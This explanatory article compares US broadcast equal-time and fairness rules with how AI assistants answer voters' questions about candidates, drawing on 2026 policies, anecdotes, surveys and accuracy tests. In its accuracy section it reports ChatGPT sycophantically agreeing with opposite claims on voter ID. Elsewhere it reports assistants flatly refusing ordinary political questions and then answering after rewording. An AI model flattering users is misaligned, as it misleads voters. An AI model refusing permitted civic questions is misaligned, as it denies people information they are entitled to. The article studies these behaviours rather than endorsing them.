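# Should AI assistants follow equal-time rules when asked about candidates?

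## What the US broadcast rules require of stations

A US radio or television station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer comparable time to that candidate's rivals if they ask for it. Lawyers call this the equal opportunities rule, but most people call it equal time. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, also had a policy called the fairness doctrine. It required stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them.

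Voters now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about candidates. These assistants compose answers with a language model, often after a web search. Some people want them to treat candidates the way stations must, while others reject any such rule or would hold assistants to a different standard. The comparison depends on what the broadcast rules require, which is narrower than the phrase "equal time" suggests.

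### The worry behind the 1927 act

Congress wrote the first version of the equal-time rule into the Radio Act of 1927. Members feared that a station owner could sway an election by putting one candidate on the air and shutting out the other. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned the House in 1926 that American politics would be largely at the mercy of those who ran the stations.

An early Senate draft would have barred stations from discriminating between candidates and in the discussion of any question affecting the public. Congress enacted only the part about candidates, then carried it almost unchanged into the Communications Act of 1934 as Section 315.

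### Equal opportunities, step by step

Under Section 315, titled *Candidates for public office* in the U.S. Code, a license holder that lets a legally qualified candidate "use" its station must "afford equal opportunities to all other such candidates for that office". The section itself gives no candidate a right to go on the air, so a station that turns away everyone running for mayor complies with it.

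**What counts as a use.** A candidate's "use" of a station triggers the equal-time rule. The FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022) describes a use as a "positive, identifiable appearance by voice or likeness" that lasts at least four seconds, in a program outside the news exemptions described below. Because the appearance must be positive, a candidate's appearance in an opponent's attack ad does not count. The appearance need not be political or arranged by the candidate. In 1976 the FCC's staff concluded that stations showing Ronald Reagan's old films would owe time to his rivals for the Republican nomination.

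Section 315 does not require equal time for what people at the station say about a candidate, as long as no candidate's voice or picture is broadcast. A talk host can praise one candidate for an hour without giving the others a right to airtime.

Only a "legally qualified candidate" has rights under the section. The statute doesn't define that term, but the FCC's regulation *Legally qualified candidates for public office* (2021) does. A person must have publicly announced a run, be eligible to hold the office, and either have secured a place on the ballot or be running as a write-in. Write-in candidates must also make a "substantial showing" that they are really campaigning, for example through speeches, press releases or a campaign committee. In 2022 the FCC added social media activity and a campaign website to the things that can support this showing, despite one commenter's objection that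 this would make the status too easy to obtain.

Presidential candidates qualify state by state, but one who has met the conditions in ten states counts as qualified in every state. A candidate claiming equal time must also be running against the candidate who appeared on air. Before a primary, only candidates for the same party's nomination count as opponents, so a Democrat's appearance gives a Republican no claim.

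Stations do not have to seek out rival candidates. The FCC's *Equal opportunities* (2010), the regulation that puts Section 315 into practice, gives a rival one week from the first use to submit a request to the station. Someone who was not yet a candidate at that point has one week from the first use after becoming one. The person making the request must prove that both candidates are legally qualified and seeking the same office.

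Candidates can hardly watch every channel, so the rules rely on station records. Each station must keep a political file, open to the public online, and record in it "as soon as possible" any free time given to candidates and any requests to buy time. If a station uploads late, the week a rival has to claim equal time can run out before the rival knows there was anything to claim, a danger the FCC pointed out when it revised the filing rules.

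"Equal time" is a loose name for what a rival candidate gets. In a January 2026 notice, the FCC (2026) explained that stations must offer "comparable time and placement" but need not provide identical airtime. Its earlier rulings depend on the likely audience, so a station can't offer a slot at three in the morning to match a prime-time appearance. The rival has no right to the same program, host or format.

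According to the Broadcast Law Blog, a site for broadcasters and their lawyers, rivals get free time if the first candidate's appearance was free, and the right to buy an equal amount if the first candidate paid. A poorly funded candidate gains little from the right to match an opponent's advertising purchases. Congress eased this problem somewhat by capping prices in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, when a station may charge candidates no more than its lowest rate for the same class and amount of time.

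The FCC's regulation also forbids stations from favoring a candidate in their "practices, regulations, facilities, or services". For example, a station cannot give one campaign a studio and a camera crew and tell the other to bring a finished tape.

Once a candidate has the time, the station has "no power of censorship" over what the candidate broadcasts. It can't cut a false claim or ask for a gentler script. This raised the question of whether a station could be liable for libel in a candidate's broadcast, which the Supreme Court resolved in 1959 in *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY*. A. C. Townley, a minor Senate candidate in North Dakota, had used his equal time to accuse a farmers' organization of conspiring to set up a Communist state there, and the organization sued the station. The Court held that a station could not be liable for words that federal law forbade it to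 remove, which leaves the candidate responsible for the speech.

### The four news exemptions

The rule originally made ordinary reporting risky. In 1959 the FCC ruled that Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, could claim airtime because newscasts had shown his opponents. Congress amended Section 315 within months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Equal time rule*, the amendment was meant to spare broadcasters the impossible task of finding free airtime for every minor candidate.

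Since then, a candidate's appearance does not count as a use if it comes in one of four kinds of programming, each of which the statute qualifies with the words "bona fide", meaning genuine:

- a newscast;
- a news interview;
- a news documentary, if the candidate's appearance is incidental to its subject;
- on-the-spot coverage of news events, including party conventions.

Televised debates did not at first qualify for any of the four exemptions. Congress had to suspend the equal-time rule for the 1960 presidential race so that John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate without the minor candidates, and the FCC did not treat debates as news events until 1975.

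The news interview category is the hardest to define, because talk shows mix politics with entertainment. The FCC considers whether the program is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose guests, format and content for their news value. A program does not qualify if those choices are meant to help or harm someone's candidacy. In the same January 2026 notice, the agency warned late-night and daytime talk shows not to assume that they qualify.

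These exemptions take most political journalism out of the rule. A genuine news program can interview a senator running for reelection every Sunday of the campaign and never invite the challenger, who would have no claim under Section 315. The rule mainly governs advertising, donated time and entertainment.

### A worked case: *Saturday Night Live* in 2024

On November 2, 2024, three days before the presidential election, Kamala Harris appeared in the opening sketch of NBC's comedy program *Saturday Night Live*. She gave a pep talk to Maya Rudolph, the comedian who played her on the show. *Kamala Harris' 'Saturday Night Live' appearance and 'equal time' for Donald Trump* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2024), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes how each step of the equal-time rule applied after the appearance.

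Harris's appearance counted as a use. She was a legally qualified candidate, she was on screen for 90 seconds, far longer than the four-second threshold, and a sketch comedy show has no news exemption. NBC filed a notice with the FCC the next day, recording that she had appeared "without charge". Donald Trump's campaign asked for time, which also had to be free because Harris had paid nothing.

Trump's campaign filmed a 60-second message in which he spoke straight to the camera, and NBC broadcast it that Sunday around a NASCAR race and its National Football League coverage. The news site Law&Crime counted two 60-second appearances, about 120 seconds in all. That was half a minute more than Harris had, in a different format and before a different audience, but it still satisfied the rule, which requires comparable time. Trump was free to choose the content, and he told viewers that the country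 was in very bad shape and needed saving, whereas Harris had traded jokes with an impersonator in a sketch.

Before the show aired, Brendan Carr, then a Republican member of the FCC and now its chair, called the booking a "clear and blatant effort to evade the Equal Time rule". The media law scholars Terry and Ugland, in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (2026), call his accusation false, since NBC offered Trump the time. Their argument is stronger, because a station may lawfully put one candidate on the air first and breaks Section 315 by refusing a proper request. Andrew Jay Schwartzman, a telecommunications lawyer at Georgetown, told Sherman and Jacobson that such last-minute requests are common in state and local races and that stations know how to handle them.

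The case also shows how much the rule depends on candidates requesting time. The same episode featured Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia who was running for reelection. His Republican opponent, Hung Cao, said that supporters were urging him to sue NBC but that he disagreed. He instead pointed out that he had spent the day campaigning in 12 towns and cities while Kaine was "a human punch-line in New York City". The smaller parties' presidential nominees had one week to file a request, but that window ran until November 9, four days after the polls closed, when airtime would have been of little use to them.

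### Reasonable access

Section 315 applies only after a station has let a candidate on the air. Section 312(a)(7), which Congress passed in the early 1970s as part of a campaign finance law, requires stations to let some candidates on. Under it, the FCC can revoke the license of a station that willfully or repeatedly refuses to give "reasonable access", or to sell reasonable amounts of time, to a legally qualified candidate for federal office.

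Only candidates for president, the Senate and the House have the right to reasonable access, so people running for governor, the state legislature or the city council do not. Candidates can claim it even if no rival has appeared on the station. Noncommercial educational stations are exempt. The FCC's *Reasonable access* (2007) extends the duty to the weekend before an election for stations that gave commercial advertisers weekend access in the preceding year.

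The Supreme Court settled what the provision means in *CBS v. FCC* (1981). In October 1979, President Jimmy Carter's reelection committee asked each of the three national networks to sell it half an hour of prime time in early December, to go with the announcement of his candidacy. CBS offered two five-minute segments, one of them in the daytime. ABC said it had not yet decided when to start selling political time, and NBC said December was too early. The FCC found by a vote of four to three that all three had broken the law.

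The Court upheld that finding, six to three, and held that Congress had created an enforceable right for individual federal candidates. Once a campaign has begun, a broadcaster must consider each request individually, weighing what the candidate needs, how much time the candidate has already had, how far a sale would disrupt the schedule, and how many rivals might then claim equal opportunities. It may not simply refuse all requests until some later date. The networks argued that these requirements violated their First Amendment right to free speech. The majority replied that the candidates' right of access was limited and helped the public hear from them. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the FCC had taken over judgments that Congress meant to leave to broadcasters.

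Under these two provisions, a candidate in a federal race can compel a station to sell time, and the other candidates then have a week after each sale to ask for the same.

### The fairness doctrine and its offshoots

The fairness doctrine dealt with issues, which Congress had left out of the 1927 act. The doctrine, which the FCC set out in a 1949 report, required stations to devote a reasonable share of their airtime to controversial issues of public importance and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views when they covered those issues.

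Under both duties, the station chose which issues to cover, who would speak for each view and in what kind of program, and it did not have to give each side equal time. It could air one side on Monday and another the following week, because the FCC looked at a station's programming as a whole. No particular person or group had a right to appear. A group that felt ignored could complain to the FCC, but the complaint failed if the station had already aired another competent speaker for that view. From 1963, a station that had aired one side in a sponsored program could not turn away the other side just because that side was unable to pay.

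When Congress added the news exemptions in 1959, it also reminded broadcasters of their duty "to afford reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". Those words are still in the U.S. Code, although the FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987.

Three narrower rules grew out of the fairness doctrine and, unlike the doctrine, gave rights to identifiable people. Under the personal attack rule, a station that aired an attack on someone's honesty, character or integrity during a discussion of a controversial issue had one week to notify the target, supply a script, tape or summary, and offer a chance to reply. The rule did not cover candidates' attacks on one another or attacks in newscasts.

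Under the political editorial rule, a station whose management endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to notify the other candidates for the office and offer them a chance to reply. If management opposed a candidate, the station had to do the same for that candidate. The station could insist that a spokesperson deliver the reply, because an appearance by the candidate would count as a "use" and trigger Section 315 again. The Supreme Court upheld this rule and the personal attack rule in *Red Lion* (1969). Both remained in force for thirteen years after the fairness doctrine ended, until a federal appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal them in 2000.

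Campaigns could avoid Section 315 by putting supporters on the air instead of the candidate. The FCC addressed this in 1970 with the Zapple doctrine, named after the Senate lawyer whose inquiry it was answering. Under the doctrine, a station that sold or gave time to one candidate's supporters during a campaign had to treat the other side's supporters comparably. In 2014, FCC staff declared that the doctrine had lost its basis when the fairness doctrine ended.

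| Rule | Who could claim | Trigger | What the claimant got | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunities | Rival candidates for the same office | A candidate's voice or picture in a non-exempt program | Comparable time, free or paid like the first | Yes |
| Reasonable access | Candidates for federal office | The candidate's own request | A chance to buy or receive reasonable time | Yes |
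| Fairness doctrine | No particular person; anyone could complain | Coverage of a controversial public issue | Contrasting views somewhere in the schedule | No, since 1987 |
| Personal attack | The person or group attacked | An attack on character during discussion of such an issue | Notice and a chance to reply | No, since 2000 |
| Political editorial | Candidates the station opposed or passed over | An endorsement or opposition by the station | Notice and a chance to reply | No, since 2000 |
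| Zapple doctrine | Supporters of a rival candidate | Time for one candidate's supporters | Comparable time, free or paid like the first | No, since 2014 at the latest |

The two surviving rules both concern candidates who speak for themselves. All the rules on what other people said about candidates and issues are gone. A voter who asks an AI assistant about a Senate race gets a description of the candidates in the assistant's words, so the closest broadcast parallels are two of the defunct rules, the fairness doctrine and the political editorial rule.

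### Which media the rules cover

The surviving rules apply to licensed radio and television stations and, in part, to a few similar services. The FCC applies both the reasonable access and equal opportunities rules to satellite television and radio. Cable operators must provide equal opportunities but don't have to provide reasonable access.

Cable operators owe equal opportunities on programming that they originate and control themselves, such as a local channel. Section 315 defines a broadcasting station to include a "community antenna television system", an old name for cable, and *Origination cablecasts by legally qualified candidates for public office* (2025), an FCC regulation reproduced by FindLaw, sets out the duty. The FCC does not apply the rule to national networks like CNN or Fox News, which hold no license for their cable channels. It wrote in January 2026 that its equal opportunities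 rules "do not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution". This is consistent with the operators' duty if "cable channels" means the networks that operators carry.

The equal-time rule does not cover newspapers, magazines, streaming services, podcasts or websites. Whether it applies to an interview depends on how the interview is delivered. If a station broadcasts a candidate's appearance on an entertainment show, rivals have a week to claim time, but they have no claim if the producers release the same recording only online. A law review note, *Make Time for Equal Time* (2008), proposed that Congress amend the Communications Act to settle how the rule applies to candidate interviews in "any television transmission", but Congress has not done so.

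Section 315 does not cover AI assistants, for two separate reasons. It applies to broadcast licensees, and companies don't need a broadcast license to run an AI assistant. A written answer about a candidate is also not an appearance by that candidate, so even a licensed station that read the answer on air would not owe the candidate's rivals equal time.

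## How AI assistants answer questions about candidates now

AI companies have no broadcast rule to follow, so each decides how its assistant talks about candidates. In 2024 most avoided the subject. On election night, according to Brown's *A Valuable AI Startup's Election Gamble*, Google blocked its Gemini assistant from answering anything about the election, and OpenAI's ChatGPT sent users to news organizations. By the 2026 midterms, assistants were explaining ballots to voters, comparing candidates and, with some prodding, naming one to vote for.

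### How an assistant makes an answer

An AI assistant's answer about a candidate depends on the model's training, the company's standing instructions, the material the assistant finds on the web, and the voter's own words. The company controls the training and the instructions, partly controls the web material, and has almost no control over what the voter types.

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it further by rewarding the kinds of answers the developer wants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls one version of this "character training". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that this training rewards habits such as treating different political viewpoints with equal depth.

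The standing instructions, or system prompt, are text that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic's includes explicit directions on political neutrality. A company can rewrite this text in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model takes much longer. But the instructions are part of the consumer product, so researchers who use the same model through a developer connection (an API) may get answers generated without them, which matters for some of the tests described below.

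A model's training data stops at some date, so it doesn't cover candidates who entered a race last month. The assistant therefore searches the web, adds the passages it finds to the conversation and writes its answer from them. Anthropic tested how often its models do this by asking more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. When they didn't search, the models answered from older training data, which didn't cover who had since joined or left the race.

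The quality of an AI assistant's search depends on which pages it can access. Several large news organizations have blocked AI companies from collecting their articles, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter post from May 2026. This makes searches more likely to turn up material from anyone who publishes with AI retrieval in mind.

An assistant's answer can depend on the voter's question, the conversation so far and anything the product has stored from earlier chats, so two people who ask about the same Senate race can get different answers. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying this variation at MIT. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, but that Berinsky warned voters against treating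 AI as a neutral source.

### What the companies promised for the midterms

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". OpenAI wants the model not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. The policy has no specific rule on whether ChatGPT may compare two candidates or recommend one.

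OpenAI is more specific about voting logistics. By October 20, ChatGPT was showing registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles them with state and local election officials. The Associated Press supplied live vote counts after the polls closed. OpenAI also refuses political advertising and bans the use of its products to produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate. Those two bans apply to campaigns and advertisers, not to what ChatGPT tells a voter who asks about a candidate.

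In a policy published in April, Anthropic promises "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" that help people reach their own conclusions. When a user asks about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot, Claude's website displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Anthropic tested its models on 600 election requests, half harmful and half legitimate, and reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. The test measures whether Claude refuses to write election misinformation and agrees to write an ordinary campaign speech, so a model could pass it and still describe one candidate more generously than another.

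Both companies run their own tests for political bias, and both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against the model, according to Bernard (2026) in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Bernard found it far from obvious that refusing is a sign of bias. Still, a company that scores its models this way has a reason to move away from the refusals of 2024.

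In September, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, promised information from the same two sources, Democracy Works for voting logistics and the Associated Press for results. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) lists three AI products that would carry it: the Gemini app, the conversational AI Mode in Google Search, and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The statement does not mention political bias or comparing candidates.

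Google's products have also handled election questions inconsistently. When Bernard tried them in June, ordinary search still returned links without AI text, while Gemini and AI Mode wrote answers.

xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear elections policy as of June, according to Bernard, who cited a San Francisco Standard report that it would "happily endorse candidates". Meta had published an elections statement covering advertisements, deceptive campaigns and account security, with no safeguards specific to its Meta AI assistant.

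Democracy Works can tell a voter when the polls open, and the Associated Press can report who won. Neither partnership supplies a vetted account of what the candidates stand for, which is where an equal-time norm would apply. The Anchor Change post, written by a Democracy Works board member, welcomed the deals but noted that they mainly address procedural questions and that "candidate information is more difficult". Assistants still depend largely on the open web and their training for that information.

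### What happens when voters ask

Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat, photographed her Los Angeles County primary ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. When Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting options, Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail. Taylor also wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican running for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

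Taylor's reworded question gave Claude a standard that her first question had lacked, so Claude had to judge only which vote would serve her aim, not who would make the best mayor. That judgment was still debatable. Two candidates would advance from the primary, so if Bass was more likely than Raman to advance, a vote for Raman would have done more to shut Pratt out. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced.

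Before Georgia's May primary, Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted answering. After he told it to rely on the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct," Johnson said.

These reversals seem to be common. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* observes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. Some users include the rewording in their first prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* (2026), a blog post about the California primary, describes a prompt in which the writer set out his politics and favorite columnists, then asked Claude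 to go through each race with the candidates' policies and endorsements, the most important differences between them, and its advice.

Voters who want an assistant to rank candidates by the voters' own values are asking for unequal treatment. A reply that gave every candidate the same space and no ranking would not answer their question.

The third case shows a different difficulty, which arises before any recommendation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours in September going over his ballot with ChatGPT. An earlier attempt to discuss politics had ended in a flat refusal. This time, ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose.

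Johnson asked about immigration in the Senate race. ChatGPT listed several positions of the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, including her support for funding border and immigration enforcement. It had found less detailed material for her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told him that it had avoided "assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". ChatGPT was probably right to be careful, but Johnson still learned more about one candidate than the other. It is hard for an assistant to cover two candidates in equal depth when one has a long public record and the other has a website with little detail.

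Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

AI assistants appeal to voters mostly because they save time. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat choosing among 61 candidates for governor, filled out his whole ballot with Claude in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore, who checked some of the assistant's links, said his research took an hour, compared with about 20 hours the last time he voted.

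### How many voters do this

Most Americans do not knowingly get political information from chatbots. In February 2026, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). The full report on that survey of 5,119 adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), found that 13% used chatbots to get news. That figure covers all kinds of news, so it includes people who have never asked about a candidate.

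In a May poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organization, 9% of voters said they had used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter, according to Anchor Change, whose author conducted the poll. The same month, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters, which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates in 2026. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% said they were likely to use AI, with young voters and voters of color the most likely to turn to chatbots. These respondents were describing their plans five months or more before most of them would vote. People often don't follow through on such plans, but AI use was also growing, so the actual share by November could be higher or lower than 15%.

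The best-known figure from another country is also 13%, though it measures something narrower than Pew's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a representative survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% had looked for information directly relevant to their vote, which the institute converts to 13% of all eligible voters. These percentages imply that about four in ten eligible voters used chatbots for any purpose. As chatbot use spreads, the 13% would rise even if users' habits stayed the same.

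All these surveys miss people who read AI text without seeking it out. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Anchor Change argues that many of them will read an AI summary and think they have only done a Google search. That is plausible for searches in general, since 60% of US adults say they read such summaries, but the argument is weaker for elections because Google was withholding AI summaries from many election searches in the first half of 2026.

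In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of people who use AI for politics said they trusted its answers. Among everyone who had used AI for political information or might do so, 43% said they did or would use it for fact-checking.

### How accurate the answers are

Error rates in published tests from 2026 range from zero to more than a third, largely because the researchers asked different questions and counted different faults as errors.

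*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US democracy nonprofit States United, is the test closest to the subject of candidates. Researchers put standard voter questions to the free version of ChatGPT and to Google's AI Overviews, then checked the answers against official state election websites. In the first round, which covered six states in fall 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In the second round, in January and February 2026, the researchers found no factual errors in 402 answers about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

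Many of those error-free answers left candidates out. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, 35.7% for attorney general, and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete in 44.4% of answers about governor. Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates for governor, accounted for much of the omission, and every written answer about that race was incomplete. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, and the assistants almost never linked to the official state sites that could have confirmed who was running.

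States United did not score an omission as an inaccuracy, but keeping a rival out of voters' sight is the harm Congress had in mind in 1927. The comparison is limited because candidates were still filing when the researchers asked. Some of the missing names might never have reached the ballot, so they might not have been "legally qualified" under the broadcast rules either. By November the primaries had narrowed the fields, which makes a complete list much easier to produce. States United calls the weakness structural because assistants that search the web only periodically will lag behind new filings. It recommends a direct feed from official filing systems, which would remove most of that lag.

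Partway through the second round, around February 2, Google began answering election questions with a bare list of links instead of a written summary, though summaries returned on some days. Spot checks suggested that other topics kept their summaries. When States United asked Google's AI why Google made the change, the answer mentioned both accuracy and making AI search more profitable. The organization treats this answer as Google's rationale, but it is weak evidence because the model may have no information about the decision. The change is well documented, and it shows how quickly a company can go back from giving one composed answer to listing sources.

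A larger test, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covered voting procedures. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states in June 2026, in both English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions about topics such as registration and mail ballots. On these, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones, and 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

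The other five questions for each state contained a false or misleading premise, such as one about noncitizen voting or tampering with voter rolls. The models mostly refuted these premises, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

ISD chose states with recent rule changes and active lawsuits, where mistakes are most likely, and marked an answer incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a required step. These choices probably explain much of the difference between ISD's result and States United's zero. ISD also tested five of the six models through APIs, without the instructions and safeguards of the consumer products, and asked each question only once. Its results predate the Democracy Works data that ChatGPT began showing in the fall.

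Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of AI assistants' answers about the midterms were "flawed in some material way". Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems with the help of a bipartisan network of experts, put 3,136 prompts on news, politics and consumer questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. AI judges scored the answers for factual errors, political lean and source quality. The company had adjusted the judges until they agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time.

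An answer fails the combined measure if it fails on any one of these counts. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. So more than half of all the election answers had no factual error and failed only on lean or sources. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, overstated the result in a headline saying the tools are "wrong 90% of the time", though an error rate of more than a third is still bad. In one of these errors, Claude attributed two quotations about Democratic campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

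The two multi-model tests put the assistants in a similar order, despite their different subjects:

| Assistant | Answers with a factual error, all topics (Forum AI) | Accurate and complete English answers on voting procedure (ISD) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 89% |
| Gemini | 25% | 84% |
| Claude | 41% | 64% |
| Grok | 43% | 66% |

A voter's choice of assistant therefore matters a good deal, and it also affects the political slant of the answers. Of the election answers that Forum AI judged to be slanted, all of Claude's leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. These percentages show which way the slanted answers leaned, not how common they were. Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed the neutrality check.

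Forum AI also prompted the assistants with two opposite claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received, an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Grok took the conservative side both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both claims without changing their position to suit the prompt.

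Before the 2026 Scottish election, the think tank Demos asked AI services about three constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, according to Anchor Change. The services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and said voters needed identification at polling stations when they did not.

None of these tests measures what voters end up believing, or how well they would have done without an assistant. On the second point, Velez told the Times that few people will spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their ballot. The UK AI Security Institute tried to answer both questions in randomized trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims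 rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. But the trials covered national issues with plenty of published material, and far less is available about a little-known candidate for attorney general.

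## The main positions: equal treatment, no such rule, or a different standard

Nobody prominent appears to be asking Congress or the FCC to apply Section 315 itself to AI assistants. Two members of Congress have compared AI companies to broadcasters, several scholars have proposed a new fairness doctrine for online platforms, and a group of researchers has suggested an equal-time rule for search results. Free-speech advocates oppose such duties. Others, including some of the AI companies, accept that assistants should treat candidates fairly but would not measure fairness by whether each candidate gets an equal share.

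### What "equal time" could mean for an assistant

As Lyons (2026) explains in *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule*, Section 315 applies only when a candidate personally uses a station. An equal-time rule for assistants would therefore need a new trigger and a decision about what a rival gets, and there are at least three ways to design one.

The position closest to the broadcast rule would give each candidate the right to have a short statement, in their own words, shown when a voter asks the assistant about the race. The Nation's *For a Public Search Engine* mentions a possible precedent, the "must carry" rule of the 1990s, which required cable companies to carry certain channels.

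Candidates can already achieve some of this effect by publishing material for chatbots to find. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat in a primary for Missouri's legislature. Chatbots gave only basic information about him and left out his focus on helping small businesses. He put a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history to his policy goals. But Lloyd had no right to that result, and a rival without a good website would not have benefited in the same way. A right to a statement would cover both candidates. If lawmakers also copied Section 315's ban on censorship, the company would have to show a candidate's false claims unedited.

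Another version would give each candidate an equal share of every answer, such as the same number of sentences at the same level of detail. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tried the equivalent for a search engine in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. They alternated results favoring one British party leader, David Cameron, with results favoring another, Ed Miliband, and called this an equal-time rule. Such a rule is easy to apply to two candidates with similar amounts of published material, but much harder to apply in a lopsided race like West Virginia's Senate contest.

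The fairness doctrine suggests a looser version, in which an assistant would have to present contrasting views across its answers as a whole. A station's regular listeners had a chance to hear both sides, but each user of an assistant sees only the answers to their own questions. An experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), also by Epstein and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a simulated voice assistant that answered Americans' questions about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. In one control group, each participant heard a single answer favoring one candidate, with an equal chance of either. The group's overall vote split did not change, although every participant had heard a one-sided answer.

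A company could adopt any of these versions voluntarily. Epstein and Robertson (2016) made the same point about search engines in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, noting that they could alternate results by choice or because a law required it. But only a law could bind companies that don't want the duty. Without one, a candidate could not enforce a right to a statement, and the company could withdraw it a week before the election. To check balance across answers, outsiders would need a large sample of private conversations, which a company might refuse to provide. Equal shares are the easiest to check without a law, since any user can read an answer and count.

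### The case for equal treatment

Advocates point to how few companies now stand between voters and candidates. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made this case in a letter to the heads of seven AI companies, released in May (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026). They argued that when one system answers political questions for tens of millions of people, even a small bias can shape voters' views in ways no campaign, broadcaster or newspaper could. They also worried that well-funded opponents can shape how a candidate is portrayed on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia. They wrote that an assistant relying on these sources gives an answer shaped by "whichever side did the most to flood the information environment".

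Lawler and Gottheimer concluded that the companies' responsibilities were becoming "more comparable to those of a broadcaster or a publisher" than to a software company's. Because broadcasters must give candidates equal time but newspaper publishers don't have to, the comparison doesn't settle whether AI assistants should follow equal-time rules.

Their requests were also more modest than the comparison suggests, since none of their six questions asked for equal time. They asked whether the companies had audited their models' answers about incumbents and challengers, how quickly the companies corrected errors that candidates reported, and whether the companies would promise not to down-rank official campaign websites. In a follow-up that Rep. Lawler's office (2026) released in July, the two told four federal agencies that the companies' replies had acknowledged "the limits of voluntary safeguards".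 They asked the agencies for a coordinated response but again did not propose an equal-time duty.

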